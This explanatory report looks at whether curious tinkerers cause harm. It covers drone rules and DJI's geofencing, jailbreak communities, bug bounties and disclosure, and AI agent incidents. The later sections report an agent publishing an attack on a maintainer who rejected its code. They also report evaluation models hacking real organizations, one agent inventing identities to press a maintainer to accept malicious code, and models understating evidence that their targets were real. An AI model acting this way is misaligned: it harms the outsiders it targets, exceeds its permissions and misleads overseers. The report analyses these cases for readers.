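The FAA began requiring hobbyists to register in December 2015. Registration helps investigators trace a drone's owner, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking off. Airport reports of drones rose from 147 a month in 2016 to 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017. Because more people were flying drones and a court suspended the hobbyist requirement for part of 2017, the rise is only weak evidence that registration failed, and no evidence that it worked.

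Hobbyists must register only drones heavier than 250 grams. The DJI Mini 3 Pro, the model that put a hole in the Super Scooper's wing, weighs just under that with its standard battery, so hobbyists don't have to register it.

Recreational pilots must also pass a free online test called TRUST, which covers airspace and safe flying. Anyone who chooses a wrong answer can correct it, so the test works more like a short lesson. Commercial pilots take a harder exam. ASSURE concluded that hobbyists probably know less about the rules, mainly because they have to do less training, but it didn't test whether TRUST changes how people fly.

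Some pilots still don't know the rules. In January 2025 a sheriff's office on Long Island, New York, stepped up its monitoring of drones around a small airport. Newsday obtained the year's incident reports, and most of the drones that deputies could trace belonged to property photographers, hobbyists and other ordinary users. Some pilots said they hadn't known about the restrictions, though they may have said so to avoid trouble. Others had permission, which the detection equipment couldn't show.

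Better teaching might help the people who didn't know, but even careful pilots can lack the information they need. ASSURE found that the usual planning maps don't show heliports, which can be hard to recognize from the ground. At one hospital in Daytona Beach, Florida, the FAA's automatic approval system can clear drones to fly over the main rooftop landing pad, up to 100 feet above the ground. A pilot who had passed the test and asked for permission could still fly a drone into a helicopter's path. The FAA has also cut back its public education on drones, according to Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* (2026).

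With broadcast identification, or Remote ID, a drone sends out its identity and position by radio, so nearby police can look for the pilot. In December 2024, Boston police used this signal to help find two men whose drone had flown dangerously close to Logan airport. The case is good evidence that Remote ID can help after a flight has started, but nobody knows how many people it deters.

Remote ID's coverage is also patchy. By April 2025, about 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones included Remote ID equipment. The sensors have a range of ten miles at most, and the United States has no national network of them. Flights typically last less than 35 minutes, so police often have little time to reach the pilot.

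Remote ID has been more useful to researchers. ASSURE compared the flights it detected around the three airports with the automatic system's approvals. About two-thirds matched no approval, ranging from 47% at one airport to 81% at another. Some of those pilots may have had permission through another process. But 22% of drone activity in the wider study was above the general 400-foot limit, so many pilots were probably breaking at least one rule.

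### Fines and the 2026 enforcement policy

In 2025 the FAA issued fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone flights and suspended or revoked the licences of eight pilots (FAA, 2026). That is about one fine for every 100 reports of drones near airports that year. Many reports didn't involve a real drone, and many real violations went unreported, so this ratio isn't the chance of punishment for any particular flight. Still, a pilot who thought there was a 1% chance of the largest fine would face an expected loss of less than $400.

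In January 2026 the FAA began requiring its staff to take legal action when a drone operation endangers the public, breaks an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. The maximum fine is $75,000 per violation. In April the agency added a fast-track scheme that offers eligible first-time offenders a smaller penalty if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. They have ten days to respond.

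Early figures show little effect. The FAA received 601 reports of drones near airports from April to June 2026, compared with 617 in the same months of 2025. The World Cup and celebrations of America's 250th birthday may have put more drones in the air and made people more alert to them, so the policy could have had more effect than these figures show. Hobbyists may also take longer to hear about the policy, and a fine can't deter someone who doesn't know they are breaking a rule.

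Registration, testing and broadcasting all depend on the pilot's cooperation. Someone who has decided to fly over a prison or a military base has no reason to register honestly or identify themselves, and a lesson about the rules may teach them nothing new. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* describes a man who had searched for a US space base's drone rules and discussed bypassing altitude limits before he flew over it. He was sentenced to four months in jail.

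Counter-drone technology can let police find and stop a drone without its pilot's cooperation, but until recently few police were allowed to use it. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) explains that local police were expected to respond first near airports, while only four federal departments had express authority to use the technology. Congress extended such authority to state and local agencies in December 2025. The technology could work against attackers as well as curious hobbyists, but only after the drone is in the air.

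### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, though it was never required to. A 2015 US bill to mandate geofencing in every drone stalled, Fortune (2015) reported. Geofencing relied less on pilots' goodwill than the other safeguards did, because it could stop a flight even if the pilot had never heard of the restriction. But it covered only DJI's drones, and according to the company, no other manufacturer was using it by 2025.

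The best evidence from the years when geofencing was active comes from Tampa, Florida. Over 19 days in early 2018, Wallace and colleagues recorded 258 detections of 77 DJI drones with a rooftop receiver. DJI had four kinds of zone at the time, each more restrictive than the last.

| Type of zone | What the software did | Detections inside |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Showed a warning | 227 in one or more warning zones (88%) |
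| Enhanced warning | Required the pilot to acknowledge a warning | 129 (50%) |
| Authorization | Required a verified account | 2 (0.7%) |
| Restricted | Prevented flight unless DJI unlocked it | 0 |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing worked only when it restricted the flight. Their data fit that conclusion, but the zones also covered different areas, and few people may want to fly in some of the restricted ones. The study couldn't show how many pilots would have entered without the barrier. None of the 77 drones was found in a restricted zone, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be consistent with up to about 4% of drones entering those zones.

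DJI later turned its restricted zones into enhanced warning zones. It made the change in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The rest of the EU followed in January 2025, and the US change began on January 13 of that year, according to DJI (2025). In November 2025 the company began extending the change to its remaining markets.

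The US change came four days after the Super Scooper collision, so it can't have caused that accident. DJI had designed its system to add temporary zones around forest fires as well as permanent ones around airports, but the system did not keep Akemann's drone away from the Palisades Fire.

DJI said regulators wanted pilots to take responsibility and had chosen other safeguards. It also had practical reasons for the change. Its policy chief told the Associated Press that in one year the company had processed more than a million requests from authorized users to unlock zones, about 2,700 a day, and that staff had to review each one. The zones also sometimes differed from the FAA's maps. Separately, DJI said the barriers had delayed police and rescue teams even when they had FAA approval. A barrier that stops curious pilots can therefore also delay people with good reasons to fly.

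The company also said there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the change in Europe. The available figures for Britain and the United States are mixed.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| UK airport incidents | 43 in 2023 | 70 in 2024; 83 by October 9, 2025 |
| UK air ambulance disruptions | 8 in 2023 | 6 in 2024; 9 in 2025 |
| US airport reports, January to March | 327 in 2024 | 411 in 2025; 320 in 2026 |

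The British airport figures, which PoliticsHome (2025) obtained, look bad for DJI. If incidents happened independently at a constant rate, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 43 and 70 less than 2% of the time. But these are reports of unidentified drones, so they have the same weakness as the Gatwick sightings, and the public may have become more likely to report them. Air ambulance disruptions, reported by DroneXL (2026), barely changed, but there are so few each year that dangerous flying could have increased moderately without the figures showing it.

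In the United States, reports rose by 26% in the first quarter affected by the change, but a year later they had fallen below their earlier level. Alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey in late 2024 had made people more watchful, which could explain some of the rise, and the tougher enforcement policy could explain some of the fall. The barriers also didn't all disappear on January 13, because American pilots had to accept an update to install the new maps.

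Other increases in Europe are even harder to attribute to DJI. Bulin reports in *In Britain, the number of drone flights near military bases has doubled* that incidents near British military bases rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025, but both years came after the British change. Fear of Russian drones was growing in 2025, and some flights may have been hostile. The Insider reported that the German Aerospace Center estimated the cost of drone sightings at German airports that year at €160 million, but it is unclear how much of that came from hobbyists, or even from drones.

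ASSURE predicted that removing the barriers would probably lead to more flights into protected airspace, based on the number of DJI drones in use and on flights its researchers had seen near places such as prisons. They couldn't test the prediction because their data ended in 2024, before the American change. Ryan Wallace led both this study and the one in Tampa. The Tampa results make the prediction reasonable, because half the detections there were already in the kind of zone that DJI now uses everywhere.

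### Data that would settle the question

A better test would use sensors rather than sightings and compare DJI drones with other makes at the same places. Suppose 1% of DJI flights near an airport entered the old no-fly zone before the change, and 3% of flights by other makes, which had no geofencing, did. If DJI's share then rose to 3% while the other share stayed the same, geofencing had probably been preventing about two-thirds of incursions by DJI drones. If both shares rose together, the cause was probably something else.

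Researchers would need to know the make of each drone, whether its pilot had permission and whether the drone had the new maps installed. They could repeat the comparison in countries where the change came on different dates, which would help separate the effect of DJI's decision from that of a local scare or a new law. A follow-up project by ASSURE collected data through December 2025. Its summary, *Analyze Drone Traffic*, reports that a significant share of flights still exceeded permitted heights, but does not compare incursions before and after the change.

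DJI could also help by publishing how many flights its software blocked before the change. The million unlock requests mostly reflect how often people asked to get past a block. It would be more useful to know how many pilots saw the block and flew somewhere else, because a warning might not have stopped them.

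## Jailbreak communities: whether they help defenders or attackers more

People who jailbreak AI models often do it mainly for the challenge of getting past the safeguards. Many of them post their findings publicly, where companies could use them to fix the weakness and criminals could use them to exploit it.

### Who takes part and why

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) give the fullest account of these people in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with those who posted most about jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

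The interviews came to 1,603 minutes of video, nearly an hour each. The researchers labeled more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into themes. They judged 28 people enough because later interviews added little. This method can show which motives exist but not how common each one is, and the paper mostly avoids numbers.

Inie and colleagues call the activity "red teaming", a military term for testing defenses by playing the enemy. They found that people who do it test limits without malicious intent, work by hand and rely on shared ideas. They also describe an "alchemist mindset", in which people try things without knowing why they work. The peer-reviewed version, *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), keeps this definition.

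Most participants jailbroke models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another would wonder whether a model would do something, then spend an hour or two trying to make it do so. Many were worried about AI and wanted to show how easily its safeguards failed. A few hoped for a job, and some liked the attention. Most were tinkerers, although those who wanted the flaws fixed were close to good-faith researchers. A few did this work for a living.

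The finding that the interviewed jailbreakers were non-malicious depends partly on how the researchers recruited them. The researchers looked where people shared jailbreaks openly, and their definition of red teaming included only open activity. The study would therefore have missed a criminal who kept a jailbreak secret or sold it. Inie and colleagues also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The 2013 survey of amateur biologists had a similar weakness, since it too reached mainly sociable people. The interviews are good evidence that curiosity drives many jailbreakers, but they don't show what share of jailbreaking is malicious.

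### Forums, contests and status

People in the early community traded ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, with no central meeting place. Professional testers also had an invitation-only Slack group. One participant estimated that the active core was a dozen people at most and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which each person builds on the last idea.

Participants were careful to credit other people's discoveries, so posting something new earned respect as well as an audience, while keeping it private earned much less. Only one participant described being criticized for publicizing jailbreaks, and it had happened once. Nobody in these communities could refuse a project, as the director of a shared laboratory can with amateur biologists.

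Company testers read the same posts. One professional told the interviewers that the team had started with methods from academic research, then went back to doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Hobbyists were helping to train the defenders before anyone had set up a way for them to do it.

A better-known community began in May 2023, when a jailbreaker using the name Pliny the Prompter opened a Discord server. Members challenged each other and invented games. Pliny told VentureBeat (2024), "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", and called each new jailbreak a personal victory over the company's researchers. Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI launched it in May 2024.

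Pliny had received many warnings from AI companies but no bans, and had carried on. Putting obstacles in the way may work badly on people like Pliny, because it gives them something to beat. They are probably a small minority of curious users, but they are the ones who publish jailbreaks.

Organized contests can give tinkerers another target. Inie and colleagues describe HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition with ten levels of difficulty. The aim was almost always to make a model print one harmless phrase that its instructions were meant to prevent, so contestants could show off the skills used in jailbreaking without obtaining anything dangerous.

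The best measurements of how jailbreaks circulated are from the early period. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that appeared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 131 communities. They found 28 accounts that had kept improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Over the year, jailbreaks increasingly moved from discussion forums to websites that collected them, so people could find one without joining a community or meeting anyone who might object.

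Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on six models with more than 100,000 forbidden requests. Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. It may not have worked throughout that time, but eight months of public exposure had not made it useless. Developers have since added other defenses, so these success rates are weak evidence about current models.

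### What a curious user obtains

The direct harm from a curious person's jailbreak is usually small, judging by what people have asked for. Interviewees' games included getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Some asked for drug recipes or ideas for crimes, but they did so to test whether the model would answer. One participant was unconcerned about a rude reply that only the user sees ("who cares, right?") but thought it became a problem once the output reached other people.

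Pictures of real people reach others easily. VentureBeat found that members of Pliny's server had shared AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift drinking alcohol, which the image generator's safeguards should have prevented. Those images were mild, but a pupil could use the same kind of gap to humiliate a classmate.

The harm also depends on what the model can do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A hobbyist who got past the safeguards on a model like that might obtain working attack code while looking for a funny answer. The interviews took place more than three years before that model existed, so their reassuring findings about direct harm may not continue to hold.

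### When somebody else reuses a jailbreak

Tinkerers can cause harm indirectly by telling others about the weaknesses they find. One interviewee noticed that a website for generating illustrated children's stories could be manipulated. The interviewee left the site alone but explained the weakness to someone else, who used it to make the site produce pictures of decapitated people.

Criminals and spies also reuse jailbreaks, but public evidence suggests they have gained little from it. In January 2025, Google reported a "handful" of cases in which hostile groups made low-effort attempts to misuse its Gemini chatbot with publicly known jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly. One group copied published text into Gemini and added its own request. Gemini supplied some code but refused a follow-up request. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that state-backed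 groups from more than 20 countries had misused the chatbot without finding any new way around its safeguards.

Google could count only the cases it noticed, and a successful jailbreak is harder to notice than a failed one. It also had a commercial reason to stress that its safeguards held. Still, the report confirms that hostile groups read what hobbyists publish.

Malicious use has become more serious since then. By November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found adversaries using AI-enabled malware in real operations, including tools that changed their behavior while running. This doesn't show that the attackers needed hobbyists' jailbreaks. Three months later Google (2026) had still not seen state-backed groups attack frontier models directly, though it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models' abilities.

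### What developers learn from jailbreakers

Developers have begun running bounty programs, which pay people to report jailbreaks privately. Anthropic used one to test its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months testing the prototype, or about 16 hours each. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

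Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although the prize was as much as $15,000. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that partial successes didn't count. He had a point, because an attacker may need the answer to only one question.

Anthropic then ran a public contest with eight levels from February 3 to 10, 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000, and one passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

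The two tests had different questions and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who succeeds. If each participant independently has a 1 in 300 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one does is 46% with 183 participants and 68% with 339. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but here one person's success helps everyone, provided that person tells the developer first.

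The classifiers were useful even though someone got past them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one with the first version of the classifiers. Anthropic also learned from the contest about attacks that its own tests had missed.

Bounties have since become a regular part of the developers' defenses. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an invitation-only program that ended that May and a successor for the Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that elicited information about biological and similar threats. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payment to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout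 to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Outside these programs, reporting a jailbreak is harder. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a security researcher who had described several ways past Anthropic's safeguards in July complained in December 2026 that a jailbreak still worked and that the company did not answer emails about such flaws. This is one person's account.

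Public evidence suggests that jailbreakers have so far helped the defenders of hosted models more than attackers. The bounties exposed specific weaknesses in time for developers to fix them, and the documented cases of hostile groups reusing jailbreaks were rare and clumsy. This judgment is tentative because attackers hide their successes, while developers advertise the bounties they run.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

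In June 2026, all users of Claude Fable 5, a major AI model, lost access to it because of a single jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company shut the models down for everyone, three days after launch, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it was about a jailbreak.

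The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, not hobbyists. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing provider. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials had grown more worried about such abilities since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that criminals could use its Mythos model to attack critical networks.

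Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding would set a standard that, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim more easily.

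The dispute may have been about more than the technical finding. Willison (2026) quoted a report in which an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix", though the remark doesn't establish why officials acted.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On June 26, the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* described this as the end of a weekslong dispute.

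Neither company has described any attack that used the jailbreak. The known harm came from the response, as it does when a fire manager grounds aircraft because of a drone that hits nothing. Customers lost access to the models for more than two weeks, then got Fable 5 back with a filter that interrupted more of their legitimate work. Whether this was justified depends on how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

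People other than Amazon's researchers also tested the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, counted the speed of the bypass against a model that was supposed to be the safe version. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes disputes over jailbreak claims to different definitions. Researchers often count any output the developer meant to block as a jailbreak, while developers tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case uses the broader definition but divides jailbreaks into minor, narrow and universal ones.

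In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security research newsletter. This finding is more serious than Amazon's under Anthropic's classification.

To make such comparisons easier, Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

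- how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain it

Most of the interviewees' games would score close to zero on the first criterion. The person who finds a jailbreak largely determines its score on the last criterion, because publishing the jailbreak makes it easy to obtain.

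### Whether to publish

Pliny defends publishing jailbreaks as "a public service". On this view, a company can ignore a private message but not a jailbreak that thousands of people are copying, and the public learns how weak the safeguards are. Some interviewees made a related argument about flaws that nobody knows how to fix. One said that people building products on AI models need to know about these flaws because some products are too risky to build until a fix exists.

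Publishing a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a lasting fix. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny said that, as far as they knew, none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. If Pliny is right, publishing jailbreaks has exposed weak safeguards more reliably than it has led companies to strengthen them. It also gives attackers methods to use in the meantime, as in Google's handful of cases.

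Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies and researchers to adopt responsible disclosure, a cybersecurity norm under which a person who finds a flaw normally tells the company first and gives it time to fix the problem. Whether this prevents more harm than immediate publication depends on how many people misuse the flaw each day and how many days it goes unfixed. The numbers in this table are invented.

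| What the finder does | Misuses per day | Days until repair | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Reports privately, and the company acts | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Reports privately, and the company does nothing for months | 2 | 300 | 600 |

The two daily misuses in the private cases come from attackers who find the flaw themselves. Publishing multiplies daily misuse by 25, so it does less harm only if a private report would leave the flaw open more than 25 times as long. Publishing can therefore be the better choice when a company ignores private reports. The finder could also report privately and publish after 30 days of silence. In the worst case there would be 560 misuses, 60 before publication and 500 after, but the deadline gives the company a reason to fix the flaw before publication.

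This reasoning assumes that a repair ends the misuse. A company can repair a hosted model for all its users at once, but it can't repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If 50 people a day misused a published flaw in such a model, there would be 36,500 cases of misuse in two years, and publishing the flaw could help developers fix only later versions.

Attackers have less need for published jailbreaks when they use open-weight models. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, writes that people can easily remove these models' safeguards and that capable attackers have long known this. Another published jailbreak may therefore help them little. Klempner thinks the main protection is that open models are less capable than the best hosted ones, especially at the hardest tasks, and that switching to one takes enough time and skill to deter some attackers.

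A tinkerer can remove much of that remaining obstacle by posting a single ready-to-use copy of an open model without its safeguards. Outside testers can therefore help most before an open-weight model is released, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or keep the model private.

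## Experiments with AI agents and coding tools: whether AI has raised the stakes

A jailbreak usually produces only text, but an AI agent can publish a web page, send code to strangers or fill in a government form. AI coding tools also let people build programs they might not have managed to write alone. Experiments with both have affected outsiders several times, and there is usually some evidence of what the people responsible wanted and how careful they were.

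### The MJ Rathbun agent

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular charting tool matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted from an account called MJ Rathbun. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published a 1,100-word attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

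The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. He had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the repairs and blog about its work, so that he could read the blog instead of answering messages. His messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent told him about a comment, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, he said, he wrote only "you should act more professional".

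The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with no jailbreak or instruction to hurt anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so he may not have written the words that best explain the attack.

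Shambaugh doesn't just take the operator's word for this, and on The Shamblog he puts the chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction or approval at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having ordered or approved it, and 5% to a human having written it while posing as an AI. His main evidence that the agent acted alone is the account's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account worked day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in, and its long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have written them by hand. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify his files, and he could have sent the agent instructions at any time.

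Given those odds, he was probably a tinkerer, but the evidence that clears him of malice also points to carelessness. For example, the attack stayed online after the agent posted an apology, which suggests nobody was supervising the agent. Leaving an agent to argue with strangers was negligent at best. Once he knew about the attack, leaving the agent running was reckless, and he has not explained why he did so for six days. Shambaugh suspects he was too curious about what would happen next.

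The operator took precautions mainly to protect himself. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept his personal data from leaking, but nothing similar protected the people the agent dealt with. He also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

His apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology and reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply. He thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had little personal information online. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the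 affair with quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. It apologized and withdrew the article. The harm is hard to express in dollars, but it fell on someone who had never agreed to be part of an experiment.

### Teenagers who built programs with ChatGPT

On November 4, 2025, a program cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, a Japanese video streaming service, in under four hours. The company briefly suspended the service. Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old the following July, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. The boy, who had been programming since about the fourth grade, found the weakness himself and used ChatGPT to create the program. He admitted the allegation and said he had no grudge against the company.

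Whether the boy was a tinkerer depends on whether he wanted the harm, not on whether he held a grudge, since plenty of thieves have nothing against their victims. Morris never wanted his worm to overload computers, but the boy's program was meant to cause the cancellations. If he had only been curious about whether the flaw was real, he could have tested it on a single account, preferably his own.

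Perhaps he wanted to see how far the program would get, and for the first few minutes that might pass as curiosity. The company then noticed the damage and blocked his access, and he got around the block about 30 times. By then he was more than reckless, because he knew more people would lose their subscriptions. He may have started as a tinkerer but had become an attacker by the end. That judgment is tentative because the police account leaves out what he hoped to achieve. A bored teenager might have seen the block as the next level of a game, much as Pliny treats a model's refusals.

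Three other Japanese boys, aged 14 to 16, are easier to classify. The Japan Times reports that police arrested them on suspicion of using other people's logins to take out mobile phone contracts with Rakuten Mobile. Police believe they obtained about 2,500 contracts in roughly six months from December 2023 and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. They had bought the logins from someone they met online, and the program that signed up for the contracts used ChatGPT. They spent the proceeds at online casinos and on game consoles.

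These boys were as young as the one in the Bandai case and had similar help from AI, but they were running a business in stolen identities. One said he had wanted attention on social media for a sophisticated scheme. Samy Kamkar also wanted popularity when he released his MySpace worm, so people can want to show off whether they are motivated by curiosity or profit. A company that sees a teenager using a chatbot to write a suspicious program can't infer from the teenager's age or skill that they are harmless.

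### Earlier experiments on the public

People were experimenting on unsuspecting strangers before agents became common. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. He then used bots to publish thousands of the model's posts on the same board. Kilcher presented this as a prank, but many AI researchers condemned it as an experiment on people who hadn't consented. He also made the model available to download until the hosting site restricted access.

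The AI Village emails of December 2025 were a milder case. AI Village is a public demonstration, run by a nonprofit called Sage, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. When the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, agents emailed unsolicited thanks to well-known programmers. One recipient, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious. The organizers then told the agents to stop sending such emails.

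An unwanted thank-you note does much less harm than a flood of abusive posts. But Kilcher chose the board and the kind of posts his bots would write, while in the later case the organizers gave the agents a vague goal and the agents chose the recipients.

### Professional testers in 2026

Professional testers have had similar accidents with far more capable models. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model got into a real organization's systems.

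The tests were hacking exercises against fictional companies, and the models were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the setup. In the most serious incident, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third involved one company's application. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other.

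Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, so it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It later withdrew part of this explanation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also found that the models' written reasoning had understated strong evidence that the targets were real. It called a second problem "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

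When Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation is an imperfect guide to behavior on the real internet, but the result suggests that the open connection was only part of the problem.

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July and deliberately left the internet connection open. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

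AISI gives several causes. It had given the agents internet access so they could fetch tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

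Other companies had incidents too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular. The next day, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed its three incidents, which dated from May, only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that the three hacked companies suffered no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

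Fewer separate things went wrong than these announcements suggest. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to the same problem. Irregular had named a fictional company without noticing that the name matched a real web address, and internet access was available by mistake. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's incident had different causes.

Later incidents at Anthropic involved no hacking. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company's tests had led to 20 visa applications on a US government website and a made-up homicide report to Philadelphia authorities. Nobody had processed the applications when Anthropic discovered them. Nineteen dated from August, after the company had published its first report and stopped its hacking tests to investigate. Curi, Caputo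 and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, link the White House's new reporting requirement to incidents involving government systems.

All these testers were trying to find dangers, so their motives were at least as good as any hobbyist's, but some were more careful than others. AISI's staff contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the company disclosed the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. That decision looks closer to recklessness than Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, which was ordinary negligence. One security executive called the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving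 the door wide open for AI hacking*.

### Why the failure rates can't be compared

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. AISI's 10 out of 122 come to about one in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high. The two organizations were counting different things, so the ratio doesn't measure how careless one was compared with the other.

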